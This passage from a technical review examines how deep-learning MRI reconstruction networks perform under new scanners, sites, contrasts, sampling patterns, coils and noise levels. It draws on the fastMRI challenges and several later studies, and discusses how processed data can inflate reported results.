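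*Deep learning-based image enhancement for improved black blood imaging in brain metastasis* also compared standard and network-enhanced images, from a technique that darkens blood vessels. Neither of two readers found a significant difference in artefacts. This contrasts with the 84.8% reported by Hakim and colleagues and would fit the idea that acceleration causes many of the new artefacts. The evidence is weak because the two studies used different networks and types of scan. Two of the four comparisons also came close to statistical significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08), so a real difference may have gone undetected.

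### What reader studies have tested

Researchers have asked radiologists to compare accelerated and full scans since the early fastMRI work. Calivá and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Recht and colleagues, which suggested that radiologists could interchange conventional knee scans with network-reconstructed scans at up to 4x acceleration. They add that some clinically relevant features still led to conflicting opinions.

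The more recent *Deep learning MRI halves time while preserving quality* compared Deep Resolve with conventional MRI in 26 patients, using 113 pairs of sequences of the brain, spine, head and neck. Deep Resolve cut the average scan time per sequence from 111 to 54 seconds. Four neuroradiologists rated the quality of the images without knowing which method had produced them, but a reader cannot tell from a clean image that a lesion is missing from it.

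Altmann and colleagues came closer to testing diagnosis in a study of 211 people with suspected stroke, 79 of whom had one. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that accelerated and conventional MRI were interchangeable on most measures and that readers were more confident with the accelerated images. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *Can Deep Learning MRI Have an Impact in Suspected Stroke Cases?*, three radiologists rated image quality as excellent in 77.1% of readings with accelerated MRI and 61.9% with conventional MRI.

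These results are reassuring for stroke, but 79 cases are too few to rule out occasional misses. Even if a reader had found every stroke on the accelerated images, the true miss rate could be almost 4%, at the 95% confidence level. The results also provide little evidence about much smaller or fainter lesions, which a network is more likely to lose.

Microbleeds, tiny deposits left by bleeding in the brain, are a harder test. In *Super-Resolution Deep Learning Reconstruction for T2\*-Weighted Images* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025), three blinded readers examined images from 69 patients and detected microbleeds better with a super-resolution network than with an ordinary reconstruction network. The reference standard was a separate 3D scan. *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) reports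 a similar advantage in 47 patients examined for brain metastases.

In both studies, the two networks reconstructed the same scans, so the differences in how well readers found small lesions came from the choice of network. Neither comparison shows whether a hospital would miss more lesions if it replaced conventional reconstruction with a network. The microbleed design could answer that question if conventional software replaced one of the networks, but it would need many lesions. To show with 95% confidence that a network obscures fewer than 1% of the lesions visible on a conventional scan, readers would have to find all of about 300 such lesions on the network's images.

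## Accuracy on a different scanner, site or body part

Reconstruction networks can lose lesions even on scans that closely resemble their training data. Hospitals also use them on less similar scans, because no training set covers every scanner, scan setting and kind of patient. For example, *Enhanced muscle MRI using deep learning* describes a commercial network that the vendor trained on 25,000 slices from healthy volunteers, all scanned on Siemens machines at 1.5 or 3 tesla (the unit of magnetic field strength). Even at a hospital with Siemens scanners, the patients are not healthy volunteers, and the coils and settings may differ from those used for the training data.

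### What changes with a new scanner or site

Different coils have different sensitivity maps, so undersampling mixes the anatomy differently. A weaker magnet gives a weaker signal relative to the noise. Manufacturers use different settings for scans with the same name, and their software processes the finished images differently. The patients change too, from volunteers to people with tumours or surgical implants.

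Some differences between scanners don't show in the finished image. Scanners usually sample each k-space line more densely than the image needs, a practice called frequency oversampling. This widens the field of view in that direction, and software later crops the edges. In the fastMRI collection, the Siemens and Philips files keep the extra samples, but the GE scanner discarded them before saving. Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2021), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*, observed that a network's SSIM can fall by as much as 0.1 to 0.4 if nobody adjusts for the missing samples.

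A change in anatomy can cause reconstruction errors even when the file format stays the same. In the four-pixel example, the data fix the sum of the first and third pixels at 8 but do not determine their difference. Suppose the first pixel was brighter by 2 in every training scan. The network then learns to return (5, 1, 3, 1) for these data. If a new patient's true image is (4, 1, 4, 1), the network adds a difference that does not exist. If the true image is (7, 1, 1, 1), zero-filling shifts 3 units of brightness from the first pixel to the third, and the network shifts back only 1, leaving 2 as aliasing. The output agrees exactly with the measured data in both cases, so VarNet's data-consistency steps would not correct these errors.

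A U-Net has the same problem on a larger scale. When trained on knees, it learns to recognize displaced copies of a knee by their shape, faintness and position, and removes them. A displaced copy of a skull, recorded with different coils, may not resemble anything the network has learned to remove.

### Why tuning exposes methods that need no training

Classical methods do not learn from scans, but developers tune them on scans. L1 minimisation shrinks every transform coefficient by an amount that depends on the weight λ, and sets any coefficient smaller than that amount to zero. If developers set the amount to 3 for a scanner whose coefficient noise has a standard deviation of 1, only about 0.3% of the coefficients that contain only noise remain. On a scanner with twice the noise, 13% remain and the image looks grainy. On a scanner with half the noise, the method still removes every coefficient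 below 3, including real details up to six times the noise's standard deviation.

Untrained networks have similar settings. For example, a stopping point that suits a clean scan may be too late for a noisy one.

Still, these settings are only a handful of numbers, compared with the roughly 30 million weights of a VarNet. One would expect untrained methods to lose much less accuracy than trained ones on a new scanner or body part. Darestani and colleagues tested this in 2021, in what they describe as the first study of distribution shift in image reconstruction.

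They compared the same four methods as in their attacks: VarNet, a U-Net, l1 minimisation and the untrained ConvDecoder, all on multi-coil data at 4x acceleration. To get more points for comparison, they varied the size of both trained networks, added a second untrained network, and ran l1 minimisation with three different transforms.

### From fastMRI knees to Stanford knees

The mildest test kept the body part the same. Darestani and colleagues trained or tuned every method on fastMRI knee scans and tested it on all 18 knee volumes from an online collection they call the Stanford set. The Stanford scans suppress the signal from fat, so the researchers used only fat-suppressed fastMRI scans for comparison.

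The two collections differ in how the scanner recorded them. The fastMRI slices are 3 mm thick and the Stanford slices 0.6 mm, so each Stanford pixel represents a fifth as much tissue and the images are noisier. The Stanford scans are also three-dimensional, which means the scanner measured the whole volume together instead of one slice at a time. Their k-space has 320 by 320 points per slice, compared with an average of 640 by 360 in fastMRI.

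The difference in k-space size especially harmed VarNet, which works directly on k-space. Darestani and colleagues therefore manually increased the resolution of the Stanford data before running VarNet on them, so that the comparison would reflect the other differences. Their published VarNet scores were obtained with this adjustment, and a hospital that used the network without it would get worse images.

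Every method scored lower on the Stanford knees, and SSIM fell by similar amounts. Darestani and colleagues plotted SSIM on the new scans against SSIM on familiar scans. The relationship was linear, and methods that did better on fastMRI also did better on the Stanford set. The example images from all four methods contained artefacts or lacked details.

This test cannot show how much of each drop came from poor training or tuning. Thin, noisy slices are harder to reconstruct, and their reference images contain more noise, which lowers SSIM for any method that removes noise. Even a method developed entirely on Stanford scans might have scored lower on them than on fastMRI. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to test each method on the same images twice, once after training it on the original kind of scan and once after training it on the new kind.

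### Between knees and brains

In the second test, Darestani and colleagues took 100 brain images and compared methods they had trained or tuned on knees with versions they had trained or tuned on brains. They then did the reverse with 100 knee images. Since each comparison used the same test images, any difference in score came from the training or tuning.

Every method again did worse after the change, and by a similar amount. For l1 minimisation, the drop must come from tuning, because nothing else about the method had changed. The knee scores varied more than the brain scores because the knee scans were of two very different types, while most of the brain images looked alike.

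Average scores fell by similar amounts, but the images differed. VarNet and the U-Net left aliasing in some brain images after training on knees, and produced vertical artefacts in the lower part of a knee image after training on brains. L1 minimisation also left aliasing in a brain image, but it does so whether developers tune it on knees or brains. ConvDecoder was more stable in that example.

Darestani and colleagues also compared each method's scores on knees and brains after training on only one of them. All methods scored higher on brains, because brain images are easier to reconstruct. A high score on a new kind of scan therefore does not show that the network suits it. A network trained on knees can score higher on brains than on knees and still leave aliasing that a network trained on brains would have removed.

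### The hardest images in the collection

The third test used images that were hard to reconstruct, with no new scanner or body part. Darestani and colleagues took the five middle slices from each of 199 fastMRI knee volumes (995 images) and reconstructed them with the I-RIM network from the 2019 challenge. They then tested the four other methods on the 100 images with the lowest SSIM. They used I-RIM for the selection to avoid biasing it against any of the four.

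All four methods lost about the same amount of SSIM compared with ordinary images. The untrained methods did no better than the trained ones, even though selecting the images with I-RIM, a trained network, could have favoured images that are hard for trained networks to reconstruct. Darestani and colleagues conclude that some images are naturally hard to reconstruct.

Some images were harder to reconstruct because less of their energy was in the fully sampled centre of k-space and more was at high frequencies. In a 320-line scan at 4x acceleration, the mask keeps about 18% of the lines outside the centre. The scanner therefore misses about 1.6% of an image's total energy if 2% lies in that outer region, and about 4.9% if 6% does. A few of the 100 images were hard instead because their reference images were noisy, which gave every method a low score.

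### What an equal fall in SSIM means

The pattern in these tests can be written as

SSIM_new ≈ a · SSIM_familiar + b

If a is close to 1 and b is negative, every method loses the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. Darestani and colleagues found this constant gap for the hardest images and similar absolute drops in the other two tests. They note that researchers had seen the same kind of linear relation in image classifiers.

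Whether equal falls in SSIM count as equal robustness depends on the scale. In the published fastMRI scores at 4x, VarNet has an SSIM of 0.930 and total variation 0.628. If both lost 0.05 on a new scanner, VarNet's distance from a perfect score would grow by 71%, from 0.070 to 0.120, while that of total variation would grow by 13%, from 0.372 to 0.422. VarNet would still score far higher. With PSNR, equal falls in decibels multiply every method's squared error by the same factor, so similar falls in SSIM do not imply similar falls in PSNR.

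### Siemens-trained networks on GE and Philips scans

The "transfer" track of the 2020 fastMRI challenge tested networks on brain scans from manufacturers they had not been trained on, at 4x acceleration. Research groups could train their networks only on fastMRI scans, which all came from Siemens machines. The organisers had announced scans from "another vendor", but the data they released contained 211 GE scans and 118 Philips scans. Participants then had two weeks to submit their results.

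Most networks did better on the Philips scans than on the GE scans. Muckley and colleagues attribute this mainly to the missing frequency oversampling in the GE files. The GE scans also used a different version of FLAIR, a type of brain scan that suppresses the signal from fluid.

The organisers sent the three entries with the highest SSIM to six radiologists. For each of six cases, the radiologists ranked the entries by how well they showed the abnormality, and scored artefacts from 1 (none) to 4 (unacceptable). A score of 3 meant the artefacts would affect the image's diagnostic quality. The table also shows the winning team's results on Siemens scans. T1 and T2 scans emphasise different properties of tissue, and some T1 scans follow an injection of contrast agent.

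| Team and test scans | SSIM, all | T1 | T1 with contrast agent | T2 | FLAIR | Mean rank | Artefact score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIRS Medical, Siemens | 0.964 | 0.967 | 0.969 | 0.965 | 0.930 | 1.36 | 1.53 |
| AIRS Medical, GE and Philips | 0.940 | 0.902 | 0.960 | 0.975 | 0.910 | 1.11 | 1.42 |
| MRRecon, GE and Philips | 0.930 | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.950 | 0.897 | 1.97 | 1.61 |
| ResoNNance, GE and Philips | 0.913 | 0.936 | 0.939 | 0.957 | 0.855 | 2.78 | 3.08 |

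AIRS Medical won on both kinds of scan, and its average SSIM was only 0.024 lower on the GE and Philips scans than on the Siemens scans. The loss was much larger among its worst results. The lowest 2.5% had an SSIM of 0.914 or less on Siemens scans and 0.802 or less on GE and Philips scans.

The ranking also changed for one type of scan, plain T1. AIRS Medical had the highest SSIM for every type on Siemens scans, but it came last of the three on plain T1 scans from GE and Philips. The radiologists' ranking in this track matched the ranking by average SSIM, but they saw no plain T1 scans, so the match doesn't show how they would have ranked those.

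All three entries blurred the images. Several networks left aliasing in a GE scan taken after contrast injection, and ResoNNance's artefact score was above the level at which artefacts impair diagnosis. One of its reconstructions also contained a false vessel or sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface). Several radiologists said none of the images they saw in this track would be acceptable, even though the acceleration was only fourfold and the winner's average artefact score was better than on Siemens scans.

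Three features may have helped AIRS Medical cope best, but the challenge did not test them separately. Its network was the largest, with 200 million weights, and its software converted data from all coil arrangements to a consistent format. AIRS Medical was also the only team to start from a GRAPPA reconstruction, which adapts to the coils of each scan.

The choice of finalists also depended on how the organisers treated the empty background around the head, because SSIM compares background noise as well as anatomy. Muckley and colleagues later masked out most of the background and found that another team would have qualified for the final of this track. The Philips scans came from volunteers, so the radiologists judged small age-related changes instead of disease.

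### Tests across several centres in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests include far more sites. One example is the 2025 edition of CMRxRecon, a series of heart MRI challenges. According to *SDUM* (2025), a paper on one network that uses these data, the 200 training cases came from five centres. The 100 validation cases came from those five and one new centre, and the 300 test cases from those five and more than five others. Separate tracks tested scans at 5 tesla and scans of children. *CRUNet-MR-Univ* (2026) lists scanners from GE, Philips, Siemens and United Imaging in the collection, with training scans at 8x, 16x and 24x acceleration.

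This design is much better than a single pair of sites for finding out how often a network fails at a new site. But to measure the effect, researchers need to report scores for the training centres and the new centres separately, because an average over all test cases could look good even if the network failed at one hospital.

*HierAdaptMR* (2025) breaks its results down by centre. It describes a network with small added modules that adapt it to different centres. The improvement in SSIM over an earlier network, HyperCMR, ranged from 6.9% to 25.6% across centres with United Imaging, Siemens and GE scanners. This range suggests that a single average would hide large differences between hospitals. The results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar hospitals, because at most one of the centres was new to the network if the scores come from the challenge's validation cases, as the paper's example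 images do.

Qazi, Bianchessi and colleagues (2026), in *FlowVN Trained on a Single Dataset Enables Rapid Reconstruction*, studied a change of site for 4D flow MRI, which measures how blood moves through the heart and large vessels. They trained a variational network on healthy volunteers at one site and tested it on six volunteers from that site and six from another, at accelerations from 6 to 22. They also tested it on scans that were actually acquired with acceleration, from six volunteers at the second site and six patients with a narrowed aortic valve at the first. The title indicates that they consider a single training set sufficient for several sites. But all the patients came from the site that supplied the training data, so the study did not test the network on patients at a new site, which is how a hospital that bought such a network would use it.

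Developers have also repeated the test on a new body part. *Are Natural-Domain Foundation Models Effective for Accelerated Cardiac MRI Reconstruction?* (2026) trains networks on heart scans and tests them on knee and brain scans from fastMRI. This is a larger change than between two still body parts, because heart scans follow a moving organ over time.

### From GE to Siemens with one subject

*Fully 3D Unrolled Magnetic Resonance Fingerprinting Reconstruction* (Urman, Nishimura and colleagues, 2026) tested how a change of scanner manufacturer affects magnetic resonance fingerprinting. In this technique, the scanner changes its settings continually, and software compares the signal from each point in the body with a library of simulated signals. The best match gives values for T1 and T2, two times that describe how quickly the tissue's magnetisation recovers and how quickly its signal fades.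 Reconstruction errors therefore lead to wrong measurements as well as poor images.

Their network alternates six data-consistency steps with a three-dimensional U-Net. They scanned 44 healthy people on one model of GE scanner and used 36 for training, 4 for validation and 4 for testing. On the test subjects, the average error for scans of about two minutes was 3.5% in T1 and 4.2% in T2. A classical method, which assumes that the signals in a small patch of tissue follow a few common patterns, had errors of 7.2% and 6.4%.

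They then tested the same network, without further training, on a scan of one person from a Siemens scanner. The results followed similar trends to those on GE scans. In an earlier preprint, Urman and colleagues describe the result as a sign of robustness across manufacturers but acknowledge some loss of performance on the Siemens scan. They show the Siemens results as images, without a table of errors, so the size of that loss is unclear.

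Testing on the Siemens scanner also changed less than testing at a new hospital might. Both scanners were 3-tesla machines running the same sequence, with the same timing and radio pulses. The main differences were the head coil, which had 48 channels on the GE scanner and 20 on the Siemens, and a slight shift in where the scanner sampled k-space. The software compressed the data from both scanners to 10 virtual coils, which reduced the difference between the coil arrays.

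A test on one subject can show that a network can work on another manufacturer's scanner, but not how often it will. Even if the network failed on 95% of Siemens scans, a single test would have a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding. One scan also gives no estimate of how much the error varies between people. Because all the subjects were healthy, the study does not show how the network would reconstruct a tumour or lesion on either scanner.

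### Whether the 2021 finding still holds

Darestani and colleagues' broadest finding, that a new kind of scan can harm any method, including one with no trained weights, has held up well. Later tests also suggest that a network often keeps its advantage after such a change. AIRS Medical still ranked first overall on scanners that were not in its training data, and the fingerprinting network still appeared to outperform the classical method on the Siemens scan.

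The claim that trained and untrained methods lose similar amounts of accuracy is less secure as a general rule. In *Physics-based simulation unlocks scaling laws for generalizable MRI reconstruction* (Shang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), VarNet's PSNR was up to 10.01 dB lower on unfamiliar public datasets than on familiar brain scans. The strongest untrained method was less accurate than VarNet on familiar scans but had no consistent advantage over it on unfamiliar ones. If the two were about equally accurate on the unfamiliar scans, the untrained method had lost less accuracy. In at least one other test, total variation withstood a change of contrast that harmed a variational network.

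These results are compatible with the 2021 measurements. Darestani and colleagues measured SSIM, corrected the resolution for VarNet, and tested one new dataset and one pair of body parts. The later comparison used PSNR and a much wider range of scans. The 2021 finding of similar falls in accuracy is best understood as applying to moderate changes, once differences in file format have been dealt with. For larger changes, a trained network may lose most or all of its lead.

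A stable ranking helps a hospital choose between products, but it does not show that the best one is good enough. In the transfer track, AIRS Medical had an almost perfect mean rank of 1.11 out of 3, yet several radiologists would have accepted none of the images. A classical reconstruction may be worse still by every score, but the hospital can also scan more slowly. At twofold acceleration, any method has less missing data to fill in. The relevant comparison is therefore often between a network at high acceleration and the hospital's existing, slower scan.

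A hospital also needs to know about its worst scans, not only the average. AIRS Medical's results suggest that average SSIM can fall by 0.024 while SSIM near the bottom of the range falls by 0.112. A test on a few scans would probably miss the larger fall. If 2.5% of a hospital's scans were below an acceptable level, a test of 20 scans would have a 60% chance of including none of them. The hospital would need to test about 120 scans for a 95% chance of including at least one.

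Clinical studies of commercial products often don't show whether their results hold on other scanners. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality*, for instance, tested one manufacturer's software on a single 3-tesla Siemens scanner, with settings the researchers had optimised beforehand. It lists this as a limitation and calls for studies at several centres, with other manufacturers, field strengths and reconstruction software.

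## Changes in contrast, sampling, coils and noise

A network may do worse on a new scanner because of a change in contrast, sampling pattern, number of receiver coils or noise level, and a hospital cannot identify the cause from the score alone. Several groups have therefore tried to vary one factor at a time. This is difficult because changing the contrast or coil usually changes the noise as well.

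### Knees with and without fat suppression

Contrast is how bright tissues are relative to one another. In an ordinary proton-density scan of the knee, fat is bright, including the fatty marrow inside the bones. Fat suppression removes the signal from fat, so the marrow turns dark and fluid stands out. The remaining signal is weaker, which makes the images noisier.

A network trained only on ordinary knee images learns that marrow is brighter than the shell of bone around it, and this can influence how it fills in missing data. The total variation penalty adds up the sizes of the differences between neighbouring pixels, regardless of which pixel is brighter. The row (5, 1, 3, 1) and its negative, (1, 5, 3, 5), therefore both have a penalty of 8, although every edge is reversed. One would therefore expect a change of contrast to harm the network more than total variation.

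Nagler, Zach and Pock (2025) tested this in *Product of Gaussian Mixture Diffusion Model for non-linear MRI Inversion*, using fastMRI knees at 4x acceleration. They ran total variation, VarNet and a diffusion model of their own. Their model applies 20 filters that respond to edges of different sizes and directions. For each filter, a learned curve gives the probability of each strength of response. The model has 1,578 trained weights, compared with VarNet's 30 million, and was trained on 5,324 images of ordinary knees.

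| Method | PSNR, ordinary | PSNR, fat-suppressed | SSIM, ordinary | SSIM, fat-suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-filling | 27.18 | 26.24 | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Total variation | 33.07 | 31.42 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| VarNet | 36.92 | 30.05 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| Small diffusion model | 33.15 | 31.33 | 0.86 | 0.74 |

VarNet's PSNR fell by 6.9 dB and total variation's by 1.7 dB, so VarNet went from almost 4 dB ahead to more than 1 dB behind. VarNet stayed ahead on SSIM, however, and the two methods' losses were much closer (0.15 for VarNet and 0.10 for total variation). The scores can disagree because SSIM is not very sensitive to errors in overall brightness. If a reconstruction is 10% too bright everywhere, SSIM drops only to about 0.99, but the pixel error at mid-grey is 0.05 of the maximum, which corresponds to a PSNR of 26 dB.

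The unfamiliar contrast probably did not cause all of VarNet's loss. Nagler, Zach and Pock (2026) report in the follow-up study, *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction*, that they used VarNet's publicly available weights. They had taken 11 slices from each knee scan without fat suppression in the fastMRI training set, so their 5,324 images came from 484 of the set's 973 volumes. If the public weights were trained on the whole set, about half of VarNet's training scans were fat-suppressed, and its lower score reflects noisier scans more than a new contrast.

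Deep-JSense provides a cleaner test, because Nagler and colleagues trained the network themselves, using only knee scans without fat suppression. On fat-suppressed knees, its average PSNR fell from 34.45 to 11.31 dB, far below that of zero-filling. Some of these images remained plausible, but severe artefacts ruined others. A drop this large looks more like numerical instability than a few edges filled in the wrong way round. The best version of the small diffusion model, however, scored about 0.45 dB higher than total variation on fat-suppressed knees, averaged over several sampling patterns. Training on a single contrast therefore does not by itself make a method fragile.

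### New sampling patterns

The sampling mask determines what the artefacts look like. Skipping parallel lines produces displaced copies of the anatomy, while radial sampling, which measures spokes through the centre of k-space, produces streaks. A network trained with one mask learns to remove one kind of artefact. This is why some of the networks Antun and colleagues tested got worse when given extra k-space data.

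Nagler and colleagues changed only the sampling mask and used ordinary knee scans. The table gives PSNR in decibels. The small diffusion model here is a larger version with 7,348 weights.

| Sampling pattern | Zero-filling | Total variation | VarNet | Small diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel lines, 4x, 8% in central block | 27.19 | 33.00 | 36.92 | 35.50 |
| Same, with lines turned by 90 degrees | 31.13 | 33.65 | 24.72 | 37.05 |
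| Parallel lines, 4x, 4% in central block | 24.14 | 31.86 | 32.16 | 35.32 |
| Radial, 11x | 28.76 | 33.24 | 20.56 | 35.10 |
| Scattered points, 8x | 32.15 | 34.35 | 23.53 | 35.84 |

VarNet was the best method with its usual mask, but it did worse than zero-filling with three of the other four masks. When the mask's lines ran in the other direction, VarNet's squared error was more than four times that of the zero-filled image. Scanner operators can choose this direction, so this is an ordinary change.

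The third row shows the effect of a smaller change. At 4x acceleration, a scan 368 lines wide keeps 92 lines in both cases, but the central block contains about 15 of them instead of 29. VarNet lost 4.8 dB and total variation lost 1.1 dB. The artefacts were different, and VarNet also had less data from which to estimate the sensitivity maps.

A simulation with one coil, and so without sensitivity maps, shows that the artefacts alone can make reconstruction worse. A U-Net trained for parallel lines at 4x scored 30.74 dB with that mask, 28.44 dB with radial sampling and 23.68 dB with scattered points. ScoreMRI, a diffusion model with 67 million weights, stayed between 33.1 and 34.1 dB with all the masks. Even a large network can therefore tolerate new sampling patterns if, like other diffusion models, it is not trained for one particular mask. However, ScoreMRI took about 129 seconds per image,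 compared with roughly two for the small diffusion model.

The small model's scores in the multi-coil tests are somewhat inflated, because Nagler and colleagues adjusted the brightness of its images before scoring, using a curve fitted to the fully sampled reference. A hospital could not do this, because an accelerated scan has no such reference.

### Why the 2021 tests found similar falls

Darestani and colleagues found similar falls in accuracy, which seems to contradict these results. But they did not test new sampling patterns, which caused VarNet's worst failures, and they measured SSIM, by which the falls on fat-suppressed knees differ less.

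Results also depend on whether the classical method is retuned for the new scans. The 2021 test kept the old settings, whereas Nagler and colleagues chose the weight λ of total variation separately for each sampling pattern. They also set aside validation scans of fat-suppressed knees and of brains, with which they could tune λ for those scans too. A hospital could do the same, since λ is the only important number to adjust in total variation.

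The results for brains are harder to reconcile. In 2021, all methods scored higher on brains than on knees, whichever they had been trained on. But with its usual mask, Nagler and colleagues' VarNet had an SSIM of 0.92 on ordinary knees and only 0.84 on T1 brain scans and 0.88 on T2 scans. Total variation scored 0.83 on the knees but 0.91 and 0.90 on the brain scans, higher than VarNet. One possible reason is that these brain scans came from only four coils, compared with 15 for the fastMRI knees. With fewer coils, VarNet's convolutional networks have more to fill in.

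### Noise

In *Assessment of the generalization of learned image reconstruction and the potential for transfer learning* (2019), Knoll, Hammernik and colleagues trained variational networks on data with different noise levels, contrasts and sampling patterns, and tested them on knee scans from patients. A mismatch in noise between training and test data lowered image quality substantially, while a mismatch in contrast mattered less. Networks trained on a mixture of data performed well across a range of settings. These early networks had few weights, so the results do not carry over directly to a modern VarNet. They still support the suspicion that noise rather than the dark marrow causes much of the loss of quality on fat-suppressed knee scans.

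A network trained at one noise level, like l1 minimisation with a fixed weight λ, can smooth away real detail on cleaner scans and leave too much noise on noisier ones. Noise also varies within an image, because parallel imaging amplifies it more in some places than in others. *SNRAware*, a study of networks that remove noise from images after reconstruction, tested how much it helps to reproduce this variation in training. On fast heart scans from outside the training data, the full method raised the signal-to-noise ratio in the blood from 13 to 70, while a version trained without realistic MRI noise reached only 19. The contrast-to-noise ratio between blood and heart muscle rose from 8 to 50 with the full method and to 11 with the other version. However, a network could also raise both ratios by smoothing away detail.

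### The number of coils

Johnson and colleagues (2021) tested models from the 2019 fastMRI challenge on data they had altered by changing the number of coils, adding noise and making small changes to the structures in the image. The models performed very similarly, although they differed in design and training. This is some reason to doubt that a hospital could solve the robustness problem by choosing another architecture of the same generation.

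A new array with more coils usually makes overlapping pixels easier to separate, because each coil covers a smaller region. But its sensitivity maps don't resemble those in the training data, which makes reconstruction harder. Some networks cannot accept a different number of coils at all, because they take each coil's image as a separate input.

*Multi-Coil MRI Reconstruction Challenge* (Beauferris, Teuwen and colleagues, 2022) tested this. Research groups trained networks on three-dimensional brain scans of 47 healthy people, recorded with a 12-channel coil on one model of GE scanner. The challenge organisers tested the networks on 50 scans from that coil and 50 from a 32-channel coil. At 5x acceleration, the submitted networks that accepted data from both coils scored as follows.

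| Method | SSIM, 12 channels (seen) | SSIM, 32 channels (unseen) | PSNR, 12 channels | PSNR, 32 channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResoNNance 2.0 | 0.941 | 0.961 | 35.7 | 38.3 |
| The Enchanted 2.0 | 0.937 | 0.960 | 34.9 | 38.3 |
| ResoNNance 1.0 | 0.936 | 0.947 | 35.3 | 37.7 |
| The Enchanted 1.0 | 0.912 | 0.907 | 30.3 | 30.1 |
| Zero-filling | 0.726 | 0.780 | 25.2 | 26.4 |

Three of the four networks scored higher with the coil that was absent from their training data. Zero-filling, which involves no training, also improved, so the 32-channel scans must have been easier to reconstruct.

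An expert in brain anatomy then compared images from the two best networks with the full scans, using 50 images for each coil. With the familiar coil, 2 of the 50 reconstructions (4%) deviated from the full scans. With the new coil, 14 (28%) did, mostly in the borders of brain structures, even though the scores had risen. The scores are averages over the whole image, so a displaced border or a lost lesion hardly affects them.

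The evidence is limited because only one expert judged the images and different people were scanned with each coil. Still, a sevenfold difference is hard to attribute to chance. Beauferris and colleagues also noticed that some reconstructions strengthened small dark spots in the white matter, while others blurred them away. They often could not tell from the full scan whether a spot was noise or a lesion.

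Designing a network to accept any number of coils may introduce artefacts. The two leading teams' networks estimate sensitivity maps and use them to combine the coil images. Some of their reconstructions contained artefacts that Beauferris and colleagues did not see in the output of networks without this step.

### Learned and randomly varied sampling

Developers can also choose the sampling pattern with robustness in mind. In *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization*, Wattad, Shor and Bronstein (2025) trained networks on fastMRI brain scans and tested them on M4Raw, a collection of brain scans from a scanner with a much weaker magnet. In some versions, training adjusted the positions of the k-space samples together with the network's weights, while the others used a fixed pattern. All sampled at 4x acceleration.

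Wattad and colleagues conclude that learned patterns help networks cope with new scans, with gains of up to 4.4 dB on M4Raw. However, the same patterns also helped on fastMRI, usually by more. The table shows how many decibels a learned pattern added.

| Network and type of sampling | Gain on fastMRI (familiar) | Gain on M4Raw (new) |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, parallel lines | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Transformer, parallel lines | 0.77 | 0.68 |
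| U-Net, radial | 5.15 | 4.38 |
| Transformer, radial | 2.01 | 1.65 |

The gain from learned sampling patterns was smaller on the new scans in three of the four cases, and in the fourth it grew by only 0.03 dB. The networks that used these patterns therefore lost about as much accuracy as the others, or more, so the patterns did not make them more robust. Learned patterns do collect more useful data, though, and most of that advantage remains after a change of scanner.

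Wattad and colleagues also varied the sampling positions during training, so that a network would not depend on their exact locations. They either shifted the positions at random or chose the changes that did the most damage. With a fixed pattern of parallel lines, training on the most damaging changes raised the networks' PSNR on M4Raw by 0.10 to 0.18 dB. Random shifts raised it by 0.04 dB for the transformer but lowered it by 0.46 dB for the U-Net. With radial sampling, random shifts raised the U-Net's PSNR by 0.57 dB, about as much as adding noise to the training images did, and barely changed the transformer's. These effects are small compared with the losses that a new mask or coil can cause.

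The way they prepared the data makes even these numbers uncertain. They merged the signals from all coils into one image and computed artificial k-space data from it. They had also enlarged the M4Raw images from 256 to 320 pixels across, which adds no detail, so the outermost fifth of the resulting k-space lines contain little real information. If all 80 sampled lines fall among the 256 informative ones, the true acceleration is 3.2, not 4.

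### Results that look better on processed images

Few public collections contain raw k-space data, but many contain finished images. Researchers often download these images, apply a Fourier transform, and treat the result as if a scanner had measured it. Shimron, Tamir and colleagues (2022) showed in *Implicit data crimes* how badly this kind of preparation can mislead.

Suppose a scanner records k-space data on a 320 by 320 grid. To make the image look smoother, its software surrounds the data with zeros to make a 640 by 640 grid, a step known as zero-padding. It then computes an image from each coil's data, combines the images by root-sum-of-squares, and saves the result. A researcher who later applies a Fourier transform to that image gets 640 by 640 values. Everything the scanner measured lies in the central quarter of this grid, but the whole grid looks fully sampled because combining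 the coils has put small artificial values where the zeros were.

The researcher now simulates a sixfold acceleration by keeping 17% of the points, or about 70,000. Masks for scattered sampling usually favour the centre of k-space. In one of Shimron and colleagues' examples, the mask kept 38% of the central quarter, or about 39,000 points. Only that quarter contains real data, so the actual acceleration is 2.6x. The researcher compares the reconstruction with the same padded image, so the score does not reveal the mistake, and a paper may report good quality at 6x.

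To measure the effect, Shimron and colleagues processed raw fastMRI knee data in controlled ways. They tested compressed sensing, dictionary learning (which builds its own sparse description of each image) and MoDL, a network that alternates clean-up with data-consistency steps. Doubling the grid by zero-padding lowered the error of all three methods by 26% to 42% at a nominal acceleration of 4x. The problem is not specific to networks, since the error also fell for the two classical methods.

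JPEG compression has a similar effect for a different reason. It discards small coefficients of the image, making it simpler and so easier to reconstruct. The reference has lost the same detail, so the score doesn't measure the loss. At the default compression setting, one network reconstruction looked the same as the uncompressed version but had a 30% lower error.

The benefit disappears when a network reconstructs images from real measurements. When Shimron and colleagues trained a network on zero-padded data and applied it to data without padding, its performance dropped by up to 47%. The images became blurrier, and fine details around the meniscus were barely visible.

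Results from Shimron and colleagues suggest that processed data can make comparisons between methods unfair, because processing can change the ranking. At 2x acceleration without compression, the network had a lower error than compressed sensing (0.0064 compared with 0.0091), but with strong JPEG compression, compressed sensing had the lower error (0.0030 compared with 0.0036). To the defence that processed data give every method the same advantage, Shimron and colleagues reply that readers also compare acceleration factors between papers, so an inflated factor makes honest work look uncompetitive.

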